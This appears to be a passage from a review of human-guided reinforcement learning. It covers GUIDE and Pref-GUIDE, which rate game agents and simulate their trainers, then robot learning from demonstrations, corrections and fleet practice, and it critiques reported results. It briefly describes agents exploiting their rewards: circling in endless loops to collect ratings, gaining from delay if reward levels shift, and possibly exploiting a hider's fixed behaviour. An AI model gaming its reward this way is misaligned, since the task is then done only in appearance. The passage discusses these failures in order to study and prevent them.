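A GUIDE trainer hovers a mouse cursor over a scale from −1 to 1 instead of pressing keys, and the software records a rating at every step. This lets people express mild doubt as well as disapproval, and it produces many more ratings. The drawback is that a trainer who looks away with the cursor still on the scale keeps giving ratings, whereas TAMER does not update its model when it receives no rating.

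To allow for reaction time, GUIDE shifts every rating back by a fixed amount, which is one second in the maze games and two seconds in Bowling. Zhang and colleagues picked these delays by trying the games themselves, then used them for all 50 trainers. The shifted rating becomes part of the reward by simple addition:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from the sum of the rating and the game's reward. It uses one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their long-run value, here with a discount factor of 0.99. So a GUIDE agent adds up ratings over time, which led Knox and Stone's agents into endless loops. The maze games happen to protect against this. They subtract 1 point for each step and no rating is above 1, so the total reward for a step before the catch can't be more than 0, and the agent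 gains nothing by circling.

The ratings can still change which route earns the most reward. Suppose the seeker can catch the hider in five steps by a route that the trainer rates −0.5 per step, or in eight steps by a route rated 0.8 per step. Ignoring discounting, the short route earns 5 points from the game alone and the long one earns 2. With the ratings added, the short route earns 2.5 and the long one 8.4. The trainer may have a good reason for preferring the long route, but if the preference is a mistake, it stays in the reward for as long as training continues, because GUIDE never phases the ratings out.

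While the person is still rating the agent, a network trains to take over the rating. It learns from four out of every five recorded runs, and its errors on the fifth determine when its training stops. This design assumes that a trainer's ratings are a fixed function of the situation and the action, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's criteria often change during training.

### Ten minutes with a trainer and ten without

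The experiments ran on a platform that Zhang, Ji and Chen built for studying people and AI agents together (*CREW*, 2024). It can run many sessions at once, and the team used it to test 50 people within a week for a separate benchmark.

The GUIDE experiments used three games. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before it turns, and which way it turns, and scores a point for each pin knocked down. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze for a treasure that stays put. Hide-and-seek has the same kind of maze, partial view, actions and points, but the target is a hider that flees.

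Zhang and colleagues report that people guided the agents for ten minutes, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes on predicted ratings. A later paper that reused the recordings gives only five minutes of guidance for Bowling. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents as training went on, under conditions the agents hadn't met in training. Each test was 100 rounds in the maze games and a single game of ten rolls in Bowling.

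They compared GUIDE with four alternatives:

- DDPG with only the game's points.
- SAC, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also with only the game's points.
- c-Deep TAMER, their version of Deep TAMER for games with continuous actions, which learns from good-or-bad ratings alone.
- DDPG with extra rewards that experts designed for the maze games. The agent earned these for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was in view.

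In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE had a success rate up to 30 percent higher than DDPG alone and up to 50 percent higher than c-Deep TAMER. These figures are probably percentage points, since the paper charts success rates and uses "points" for a similar comparison. GUIDE also reached the level of the ordinary algorithms in half the training time.

Part of the early advantage seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback in Find Treasure, GUIDE agents were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG agents, though DDPG later caught up. A person can see at once that an agent is wandering around its starting corner, but the game's points don't reflect this until the agent happens to find the treasure.

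Besides using a different interface, GUIDE used the game's points and planned ahead, and c-Deep TAMER did neither. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that hovering is better than pressing keys. That would take an experiment that changes only the interface.

### Two examples of the stand-in at work

Zhang and colleagues looked at the learned rating model's predictions on runs it wasn't trained on and judged that it gave effective feedback. They discuss this check under the heading "ablations", though an ablation normally removes a component and measures what changes.

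The conference version by Zhang and colleagues shows four steps from each of two such runs. The predicted ratings lie between −0.41 and −0.27 in the run where the agent doesn't reach its target, and between 0.17 and 0.28 in the run where it does. So the model rated the successful run higher, but it barely distinguished between steps within either run. The expert-designed reward for the unsuccessful run ranged from −1.63 to 1.05, which means that some of its steps were much better than others. An agent needs this kind of information to learn which of its moves to change.

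Two examples are too few to establish how often the model is right. No one rated these runs, so the model's predictions can't be compared with human judgement. The team had set aside a fifth of the recorded runs with their ratings, but doesn't report how well the model predicted those ratings.

### Turning drifting ratings into comparisons

Two of the GUIDE researchers, Ji and Chen (2025), later studied the post-guidance phase in *Pref-GUIDE*. They used GUIDE's recorded ratings and saved agents to train new reward models, without collecting more human feedback.

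Ji and Chen suspected that trainers had changed their standards during training. A trainer might reward a seeker for exploring at first, but later expect it to head for the target. To check, they used an image-recognition network to find stretches of play that looked alike, then compared the ratings trainers had given them. In the maze games especially, trainers often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches at least 100 steps apart.

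This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but not why. Trainers could also have been careless or slow, or could have reacted to a detail that the image network missed, such as a hider a few pixels away. But drift has independent support from MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, in which people's ratings of a step depended on how the dog had behaved before. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the difference between human feedback and ordinary reward as a central theoretical result of this research.

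Pref-GUIDE's remedy is to compare ratings only with others given at almost the same time. Suppose that each rating f is the sum of the behaviour's quality q and the trainer's current generosity b. The difference between two ratings is then

$$f_i-f_j=(q_i-q_j)+(b_i-b_j).$$

Although b may change a lot over ten minutes, it hardly changes over a few seconds, so over that shorter time the last bracket is close to zero and the difference mostly reflects quality.

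The individual version of Pref-GUIDE works as follows:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds. Each belongs to a short clip of three images and the agent's actions.
2. It compares every clip in this window with every other, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, it counts the pair as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, that means a difference of less than 0.1. Otherwise, the clip with the higher rating wins.
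4. It moves the window along by one rating and repeats.
5. It trains a reward model for that trainer on all the comparisons.

Ten minutes of feedback at two ratings a second produces 1,200 ratings. The windows yield about 10,800 different pairs, many of which appear in several windows. These pairs add no new human judgements, but the model now learns from differences that the trainer's drift affects much less.

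The reward model gives each clip a score r. The chance that clip A beats clip B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the comparisons.

The method works well when a trainer only becomes stricter, but less well when the trainer's preferences change. In Ji and Chen's example, the trainer wants the agent to explore in the early windows and head for the target in the later ones, so the comparisons conflict and the model has to compromise between them.

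Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 2 to every score changes none of the probabilities, but it would change what the agent learns. A seeker that loses 1 point per step would instead gain 1, so it would no longer have a reason to hurry. Ji and Chen don't describe how they set this level, but their results suggest that the level did no great harm in these games.

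### Fifty models vote

A model trained on one person's ratings also learns that person's lapses and quirks. The voting version of Pref-GUIDE therefore trains a model for each of the 50 trainers and uses all of them to compare every pair of clips. A tie counts as half a vote, so if 35 models rate clip A higher, 10 rate clip B higher and 5 rate them about the same, A's score is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. The method then trains a final reward model on these scores.

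Ji and Chen then resumed training from the saved agents, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game, and averaged the results over five runs. They reported results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests.

| Reward model | Top 15 trainers | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE, individual | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
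| Pref-GUIDE, voting | Best in all three games | Best in all three games |

In both maze games, the voting version also did better than DDPG with the expert-designed reward, which Zhang and colleagues had regarded as an upper limit for GUIDE.

The comparison method did worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, so it isn't always enough by itself. It corrects for slow changes in a trainer's standards, but if the trainer wasn't paying attention, the differences between neighbouring ratings are mostly noise. GUIDE's simpler model, which predicts the ratings directly, may then average away some errors that the comparisons keep.

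In ablation tests, Ji and Chen found that the individual version did noticeably worse when they removed either the five-second window or the allowance for ties. They ran these tests only with the top 15 trainers, so the results don't show whether the same settings suit people who give less careful feedback. For the voting version, they tried counting only which side had the majority, and training one model on everyone's pooled comparisons. Neither did as well as graded votes in the maze games. Ji and Chen suggest that pooling mixes contradictory labels for similar behaviour, while graded votes preserve how much the trainers disagreed.

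The voting version succeeded, but it needed ten minutes of feedback from each of fifty people, or more than eight hours in total, for each maze game. An organisation with one trainer and ten minutes could use only the individual version, which lost to GUIDE in one of the games.

### The run that nobody reported

None of these comparisons shows whether a learned reward model is better than none. During training, Zhang and colleagues add the human ratings to the game's points. They describe the predicted ratings as standing in for the human ones in GUIDE's second phase, so the seeker evidently still received the points. A half-trained seeker that already catches some hiders gets useful information from those points, so it might have kept improving without the predicted ratings.

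The table shows the runs that would help to settle this.

| Starting agent | Reward in the later phase | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Game's points only | Yes |
| Untrained | Game's points and expert-designed reward | Yes, in the maze games |
| Trained with a person | GUIDE's predicted ratings | Yes |
| Trained with a person | Pref-GUIDE's learned reward | Yes |
| Trained with a person | Game's points only | No |

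GUIDE's lead over plain DDPG in the second ten minutes could be left over from the first ten, because an agent that has had a person's help starts the second phase ahead and may stay ahead even without the stand-in. Only the run in the last row, which starts from the same saved agent, would separate the effect of the stand-in from the effect of that head start.

Pref-GUIDE provides good evidence that the choice of reward model matters in the post-guidance phase. Its agents start from the same saved points as GUIDE's, so when the voting version does better, the reward model is the likely reason. But the comparison only ranks the reward models against one another. GUIDE's model could be slowing the agents down, and the voting version could be slowing them less or helping a little.

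Ji and Chen also don't explicitly say whether the game's points continued in their own runs. If they had switched the points off, their result would be more impressive, because the learned reward would have driven all the later improvement.

The missing run, with no predicted ratings after the trainer leaves, would need care. By then, the critic has learned values that include the ratings. If the ratings suddenly stop, those values are wrong, and the agent may get worse until the critic adjusts. Someone who measured only the first few minutes could mistake this decline for proof that the learned model was essential. The 50-minute phase in Pref-GUIDE is long enough to show whether the agent recovers, and phasing out the predicted ratings gradually in another run would also help.

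An outside group could attempt a replication without recruiting trainers, because *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) provides 31.2 gigabytes of saved agents under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

The closest later evidence comes from a different task, in which a simulated off-road robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of pairs of runs, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained a reward model on both. They then froze the model and trained the robot on the environment reward plus the model's predictions, weighted at 0.2. The robot reached the goal in 77.5% of tests, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on the environment reward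 alone.

This result makes it more plausible that a frozen model of human judgement can add something useful. The environment reward already included credit for progress and a penalty for getting too close to obstacles, so the learned model had to improve on fairly detailed guidance. But the test covered only four layouts, and neither robot started from human-guided training, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent like GUIDE's seeker when its trainer leaves halfway through.

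Nayak and colleagues also dealt with the problem that comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. They penalised their model for giving large scores and for changing them abruptly from one step to the next. A similar penalty might make Pref-GUIDE safer in games where the agent can benefit from delay.

### Why some people trained better agents

Before training any agents, GUIDE's participants took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, reacted to a change of colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, solved two kinds of puzzle with shapes, and identified a maze from a video of someone moving through it. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents on average. Scores on the two shape puzzles were the best predictors of agent performance overall, and people with quicker reactions tended to get better results in hide-and-seek.

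The reaction-time result makes sense given GUIDE's fixed delay. In the maze games, GUIDE uses a one-second response delay for everyone. At two ratings a second, if someone takes a second and a half to respond, each rating is attached to the step after the one they meant. This matters little when the target is a treasure, but a hider may have changed direction by then. Measuring each person's delay before the session might reduce this disadvantage, though nobody has tested it here.

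The strength of the overall relationship between test ranking and agent performance is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 with a p-value of 0.001, but a correlation can't be greater than 1. The published conference version contains the same number. A misplaced decimal point wouldn't explain both figures, because with 50 people a correlation of 0.7522 would have a p-value far below 0.001, and a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The error doesn't affect the success rates, but it makes the reported correlation unfit to quote.

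The CREW benchmark found a similar pattern with c-Deep TAMER. People with better scores on three of the tests trained better agents in Find Treasure, and people with faster reactions did so in hide-and-seek. Zhang, Ji and Chen called these early explorations and declined to draw a general conclusion. *A Launch Pad for Human-AI Teaming*, Duke Pratt School of Engineering's announcement of CREW, goes further, reporting that such skills "significantly influence" how well people work with an AI agent. But the benchmark found only a correlation, and people who do well on shape puzzles may also play more video games or try harder in experiments.

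Ji and Chen counted how often each group's models voted with the majority in Pref-GUIDE. In Find Treasure, the models of the top 15 trainers cast 29.85% of the winning votes, and those of the bottom 15 cast 29.77%. Each group made up 30% of the trainers, so models trained on low scorers' ratings agreed with the majority about as often as those trained on high scorers' ratings. The high scorers' advantage may have come less from what they approved of than from the timing of their approval, or from having better agents at the end of the guided phase.

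The voting version produced similar agents whether Ji and Chen looked at the top 15 trainers or all 50, and they conclude that voting makes the result less dependent on any one person. Their conclusion is probably right, but in their description all 50 models vote in both cases. The two groups have different saved agents and clips but the same voters, so one would expect similar results.

### The paper and the press release

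Duke's Pratt School of Engineering announced in December 2024 that GUIDE performed up to 30% better than the best existing human-guided methods. In the paper, however, 30% is the gain over DDPG, which had no human guidance. The gain over the human-guided c-Deep TAMER is up to 50%, so the announcement understated GUIDE's advantage over that method.

The announcement also treats it as established that people are needed for only a short time and that the seeker can keep training long after its trainer tires. The GUIDE paper covers ten minutes of such training and lacks the run that would show whether the simulated trainer caused the progress. Pref-GUIDE later extended the period to 50 minutes, which supports the claim that agents can keep training, but not the claim that the simulated trainer is why they improve.

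In the announcement, Boyuan Chen defends the approach by pointing out that many coaches have led players to championships without having been champions themselves. This is a good reason to use untrained people as trainers, but a weaker reason to trust the network that replaces them. A human coach can notice an unfamiliar trick and think about it, while the network can only extrapolate from ten minutes of one person's ratings.

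The test environments were "dynamic and unpredictable" in some ways. CREW can generate random mazes, and the agents faced conditions they hadn't trained on. But Zhang and colleagues describe only one rule for the hider, and they report no tests with a faster hider, one that hides in corners, or one that learns. An agent that has learned to exploit how this hider bounces off walls could score well in every new maze and still fail against a different hider.

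Zhang and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They describe their tasks as moderately complex and leave larger environments to future work. They acknowledge that they haven't found a way to reduce the effect of differences between trainers and don't yet understand how the simulated trainer interprets the agent's behaviour. Pref-GUIDE made progress on the differences between trainers. Its window and tie settings were the same for everyone, and Ji and Chen suggest that a short warm-up session could tailor them to each person.

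The same laboratory also tried a different kind of guidance on a harder version of hide-and-seek. *Teaching Theory of Mind to Robots to Enhance Collaboration* (Kingery, 2025) describes a system called HUMAC, in which three seekers chase three faster hiders among random obstacles. One person briefly took control of individual seekers at important moments, for 40 minutes in all, instead of rating them. Seekers that only chased the nearest hider succeeded 36% of the time. After the guidance, the team succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and 80% with physical vehicles.

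## Can robots taught by demonstration and correction go on without corrections?

In the HUMAC experiments, a person guided the seekers by taking the controls. Many robots that handle objects learn in a similar way. People first demonstrate the task, usually by operating the robot remotely, and later take over when it goes wrong. They hope takeovers will eventually become unnecessary. Two recent projects show that robots can keep improving without further corrections, but in both, people still judged the results and put the objects back.

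### Why copied behaviour drifts

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The policy may be accurate in the situations the expert reached. But a small mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, such as a centimetre to the side of a cup, where it has no example to copy. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, and each further mistake can take it further off course.

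Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and that every wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step t costs all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

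$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2.$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the sum is about 50 and the simpler bound εT² is 100, which is the whole run. Both are overestimates, because they ignore the chance that the robot has already gone wrong earlier. The exact figure for this worst case is

$$100-\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.99^t\approx 37.$$

A policy with a 1% chance of error at each step can spend more than a third of a 100-step run doing the wrong thing if it can't recover from its first mistake. If it could recover immediately from every mistake, it would average one wrong step.

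Longer tasks are disproportionately harder. With an error rate of 0.001, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps in the worst case, from 4.9 to 18.8. Real robots usually do better because they can often recover from small errors. But some runs are much longer than 200 steps, such as the phone-packaging task described below, which takes about 3,500.

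### Collecting expert actions where the robot goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in 2011. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. The training data then include the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. If the robot learns to undo each mistake within three steps, a policy with the error rate above wastes about three steps in 100, and the total number of wasted steps grows in proportion to T instead of T².

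Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that DAgger is hard work for the expert, who must choose an action for every situation the learner visits, including many that neither the expert nor a good learner would ever reach. Experts who do this live, while the learner is driving, also tend to respond late and then overcorrect, because they don't control what the car does next.

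In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot, takes over when they judge it necessary, brings it back to a good position and returns control. Only the person's actions become training data.

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, also learns from the periods when the person does not intervene, and treats the robot's actions during them as good enough. When the person takes over, the method infers that the robot had got into a bad situation and that the person's actions show a way out. It turns these judgements into constraints on the robot's value estimates, so that accepted behaviour scores better than behaviour that led to a takeover. A car that skids towards the edge of a track can then learn both to avoid the edge and to get back from it. In driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred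 samples.

Expert Intervention Learning counts an uninterrupted run as good, so it needs a supervisor who is paying attention and has consistent standards. Once the supervisor leaves, an uninterrupted run no longer implies approval, and software that kept counting such runs as good would reinforce whatever the robot happened to do. TAMER avoids this problem because it learns nothing from a trainer's silence.

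A separate problem arises when a person takes over because of something the robot can't observe. Even when the person and the robot can see the same things, the correction may be a poor example to copy.

### Corrections that teach the wrong lesson

HG-DAgger assumes that people's corrections are worth imitating. *ROVE* (2026) describes tests of this assumption on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot by moving their own body. Taking over in the middle of a task is awkward. The operator has to match the robot's pose, can't feel what it is touching, and often hesitates or pulls back before making progress.

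The researchers gave the robot two tasks, putting bread into a toaster and erasing a whiteboard. On both tasks, the HG-DAgger policy did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. The researchers' own method treats the operator's initial adjustment separately from the recovery that follows, and uses a learned value function to favour the useful parts. Over three rounds of practice and correction, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

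Recordings of corrections usually also contain the original mistake, and a robot that imitates the whole recording may learn both. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) first train the robot only on the part of each recording from the start of the recovery, so it can learn what to do with an empty gripper without learning to drop the object. They then train it on the full recordings, with the actions that led to trouble labeled 0 and the recovery labeled 1. When the robot works alone, it always receives the label 1 as an input. On tasks with deliberately introduced errors, the method raised average success from 20% to 75%.

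### Who earned the success?

Takeovers can also distort a robot's estimates of how good its actions are. For example, a robot might jam a cup against the side of a holder, and a person might then free the cup so that the task ends in success. A critic, the network that estimates long-run value, scores an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. If people usually rescue jammed cups, the critic assigns a high value to a jammed cup and therefore a good score to the action that jammed it.

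The score measures what the robot and the person correcting it achieve together, so it is accurate only while that person is present.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) deals with this by adding a second critic that stops counting at a takeover. For a short sequence of K actions, its training target is

$$y=R-c\,m+(1-m)\,\gamma^K Q_{\text{next}}.$$

R is the reward received during the sequence, and Q_next is the critic's estimate of what follows. The marker m is 1 if the robot performed most of this sequence and a person performed most of the next one, and 0 otherwise. The constant c is a penalty for needing help. If rescues succeed 90% of the time, R is 0, and discounting is negligible, the target for the jamming action is 0.9 with an ordinary critic and −0.2 with the second critic when c is 0.2.

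The person's actions stay in the training data, so the robot can still learn from the correction. The system also keeps the ordinary critic, and uses the second one to discourage changes that look worse than what its original policy would have done. The researchers tested the system on placing a coffee cup, working a latch and handling an egg, and measured each success rate over 30 unassisted trials. It did better than the alternatives they tried, but touch sensing was also part of the design, so the result doesn't measure the value of the second critic alone.

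### Letting a model decide when to step in

Even a perfect method for learning from takeovers needs someone to watch the robot and decide when to intervene. HIL-SERL, a widely used method that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and the policy learns from a mixture of the two. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that operators using HIL-SERL controlled the robot for an average of 34.3% of its training steps across five tasks.

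UniIntervene transfers much of this work to a model that estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. A low estimate isn't enough reason to interrupt, since a robot may have to let go of an object to get a better grip. The model therefore looks for a lack of progress over several steps, using a risk score

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\delta-\Delta V_{t-i}\big].$$

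Here δ is the progress expected per step, ΔV is the actual change, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. If δ is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for five steps, the shortfall is 0.1, ignoring the weights. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if V is 0.9, because the task is nearly finished.

When the risk passes a threshold, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for similar trouble and finds a better situation that the robot reached afterwards. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards a similar one. With this help, human control fell to 14.6% of training steps, and success after training rose from 81% to 88%. Each method had 20 test runs per task, so the improvement amounts to seven runs in 100.

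The model can misjudge progress and step in too early or too late. Its memory may also lack a useful example for a new kind of failure. Deng and colleagues still rely on people for rare or unsafe situations.

A successor system, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), reduces human control much further. It learns when to let the policy act, when to steer the robot towards a demonstrated path, and when to run a program that already contains the structure of the task. People controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, but the policy received help in 56% of the steps, almost all of it automatic.

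Lin and colleagues regularly withheld the automatic help for short periods to find out what the policy could do by itself. They lengthened these periods when the robot made enough progress and shortened them when it strayed too far. On a ring-moving task, the policy's own success rate rose from 0 to 88% during training, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. The policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks in which the researchers tried removing the built-in program.

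The percentage of steps under human control is also an unreliable measure for comparing progress across papers. The same laboratory reported 30.5% for wiping a whiteboard with HIL-SERL in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. Operators and set-ups probably affect this figure as much as the learning method does.

### RECAP: learning which actions were better than usual

A robot can also improve from its own attempts if someone tells it which ones succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied this idea to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a pretrained model that reads images and instructions and outputs movements. The team works at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and calls its training method RECAP. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and further demonstrations of the particular task, the robot improves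 in rounds:

1. It attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Each step costs 1, and failure costs a large additional amount.
3. The software uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, and marks the action "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Otherwise it marks the action "negative".
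4. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot later performs the task, the software always supplies the positive mark.

Suppose that the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and that 20 steps later it predicts 70. The robot has done 30 steps' worth of work in 20, so the advantage is

$$-20+(-70)-(-100)=10.$$

If the second prediction is 95, the advantage is −15. This lets RECAP identify a fumble in a successful attempt or a good approach in a failed one. A robot trained to copy every successful attempt would copy the fumbles too.

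Corrections alone can't teach a robot everything. They can help it recover a dropped cup, but they are a poor way to teach it to fold a little faster. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot is disruptive and that even experts don't correct it consistently. They also restart each round of training from the pretrained model to avoid gradual drift. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that restarting was the most reliable choice for language models.

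The main measure was throughput, or successful completions per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. The practice rounds more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These long runs show endurance, but the measured trials are better evidence of reliability because they give success rates.

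Most of these results came from a mixture of unaided attempts and corrections. Two laundry experiments used no corrections during the practice rounds, so they are more direct evidence of what happens after a teacher stops helping. In the first, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 attempts each raised throughput by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so most of the later improvement was in speed.

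The second experiment used one orange T-shirt, laid out so that the starting policy often folded it incorrectly. Success required the collar to be centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The task was narrow, but the result shows that a robot can unlearn a specific error without anyone demonstrating the correct behaviour, provided that it sometimes behaves correctly by chance.

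RECAP has two potential weaknesses when people take over from the robot. It marks every human correction as positive, which would be a mistake with the hesitant operators who controlled the humanoid in *ROVE*. It may also credit the robot with a success when a person rescued the attempt, the problem *TORL-VLA* addresses. Neither weakness could have affected the practice data in the laundry experiments that used no corrections.

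People still labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes, and Amin and colleagues say the system isn't fully autonomous. The robot also explores very little. It depends on random variation in its own behaviour, or on a person, to discover a new solution.

### Ninety-six robots and no new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) is the most direct test of whether robots can keep learning after corrections end. The researchers first trained robots on five tasks using demonstrations and then HG-DAgger, with people correcting several robots in parallel. The corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. After that, the robots learned only from actions they had performed themselves.

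A robot that imitates only its successful attempts trains mostly on what it can already do. If it makes 100 attempts from an easy starting position, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 from a hard one, where it succeeds 10% of the time, its successes will include 90 easy attempts and only 10 hard ones. Of its 100 failures, 90 will be from the hard position, so the failures are a good guide to what the robot should practise.

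The fleet's learning method uses failures in this way:

1. An operator labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the software stores the successes.
2. After a failure, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the recording does. Leaving out the end helps if the operator was slow to register the failure.
3. It compares the clip's camera images and joint positions with every stored success. The successful robot may take up to twice as long over the matching movement, so the timing needn't be identical.
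4. It selects the ten closest matches, adds a second of action before and after each, and makes training draw on them more often.
5. The policy learns to imitate the selected actions, and the updated policy goes back to the robots.

Failed attempts are used only to choose which successful actions get extra weight in training, and the failed attempts' own actions are never copied. If one robot misses the slot for a charger, it can learn from another that was in nearly the same position and got the charger in. The extra weight fades as new failures arrive, roughly halving after every five searches for successful actions unless the same actions come up again.

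The researchers tested each policy in 120 unassisted trials, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The table gives success rates before and after the fleet learned from its own attempts.

| Task | Robots in training | After corrections | After learning without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
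| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Flower arranging improved by a single trial, but failures in phone packaging fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2. In the packaging task, which takes two to three minutes, the robot puts five items into a box and closes it.

The researchers compared their method with RECAP and with RLT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the actions of a fixed policy. RECAP and RLT started from the same policies and received further human corrections, but their average success rates were 11.5 and 12.3 percentage points lower, respectively. This doesn't establish that corrections are unhelpful, because RLT trained on only one robot and RECAP had only one round of improvement. Amin and colleagues found that box assembly needed two rounds before its throughput improved. The fleet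 also beat six human operators by 16.7 points on average, but the operators were controlling the robots rather than using their own hands.

The test robots were the same model as the training robots and performed the same tasks. Their success shows that the policy can work despite small differences between individual machines, but not that it would work on another kind of robot or learn a new task without corrections.

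### When practice makes a robot worse

The fleet's gains depended heavily on how it used its experience. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packaging reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and trained on all stored successes equally, the rate reached only 64.2%, 15 percentage points below that of the robots' starting policy, even though every action they imitated came from a successful attempt.

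Other settings mattered too, so copying the general idea with different settings could produce a worse robot. Without the extra second on each side of a match, success fell to 57.5%. Sending out new policies too often, or letting old priorities fade too quickly, also produced results below the starting level.

Training with a small fleet can also reduce success, as it did with eight robots on stool assembly and phone packaging. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match their failures. In the example with easy and hard starting positions, there are only 10 successes from hard positions to match with 90 failures, and a smaller collection might have none. Each robot practised for the same amount of time whatever the fleet's size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the number of robots or the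 number of attempts mattered more.

These failures resemble an earlier negative result in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024). Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations, had the robots practise, and added the successful attempts to the training data. Across seven simulated and real tasks, the gains were roughly 10%. More practice data usually stopped helping after a while and sometimes made the policy worse. A few more human demonstrations often improved the policy more than even ten times as much data from the robot.

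Mirchandani and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, often on a few dozen demonstrations or fewer, whereas RECAP and the fleet started with large pretrained models. Pretraining was one of several differences between that study and the recent successes. It can't fully explain their different results, because the fleet's pretrained policy also got worse when it imitated all its successes equally.

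The amount of practice isn't the whole explanation either. Mirchandani and colleagues added at most a few hundred successful attempts per task, while one training run with 96 robots produced 9,834 attempts in a day. Yet RECAP improved T-shirt folding with 600 attempts in total. Some of that improvement was in speed, which Mirchandani and colleagues didn't measure, but the orange T-shirt experiment raised the success rate with 1,200 attempts.

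The evidence is strongest for the choice of what to learn from, since the fleet researchers changed only that. RECAP also selects what to learn from, by distinguishing good actions from bad ones within an attempt. When Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two other reinforcement learning methods, neither did nearly as well as RECAP. Luo and colleagues describe the underlying problem as practice that doesn't address what the robot still lacks, such as collecting more examples of grasps it already makes well.

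Selection may still need a good starting policy. Mirchandani and colleagues tried giving more weight to unusual actions and situations, with inconsistent results. They also collected new data from starting positions near earlier failures. Robot attempts from those positions were no more useful than randomly chosen ones, but human demonstrations were especially useful. The team's weaker policies may have produced too few good recoveries to select. Nobody has tested the fleet's method on such a policy, so this is a guess.

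### The labour that replaced corrections

Mirchandani and colleagues also showed that practice without a teacher takes a lot of work. They first tried to have a robot fold socks, which required software that could recognise a properly folded sock. Even after training on 200 demonstrations and 700 labelled attempts, the software was wrong 10 to 20% of the time. If a robot succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the software misjudges 15% of both successes and failures, about 29% of the attempts it accepts as successes are really failures, and a robot trained on the accepted attempts will learn to imitate those failures too.

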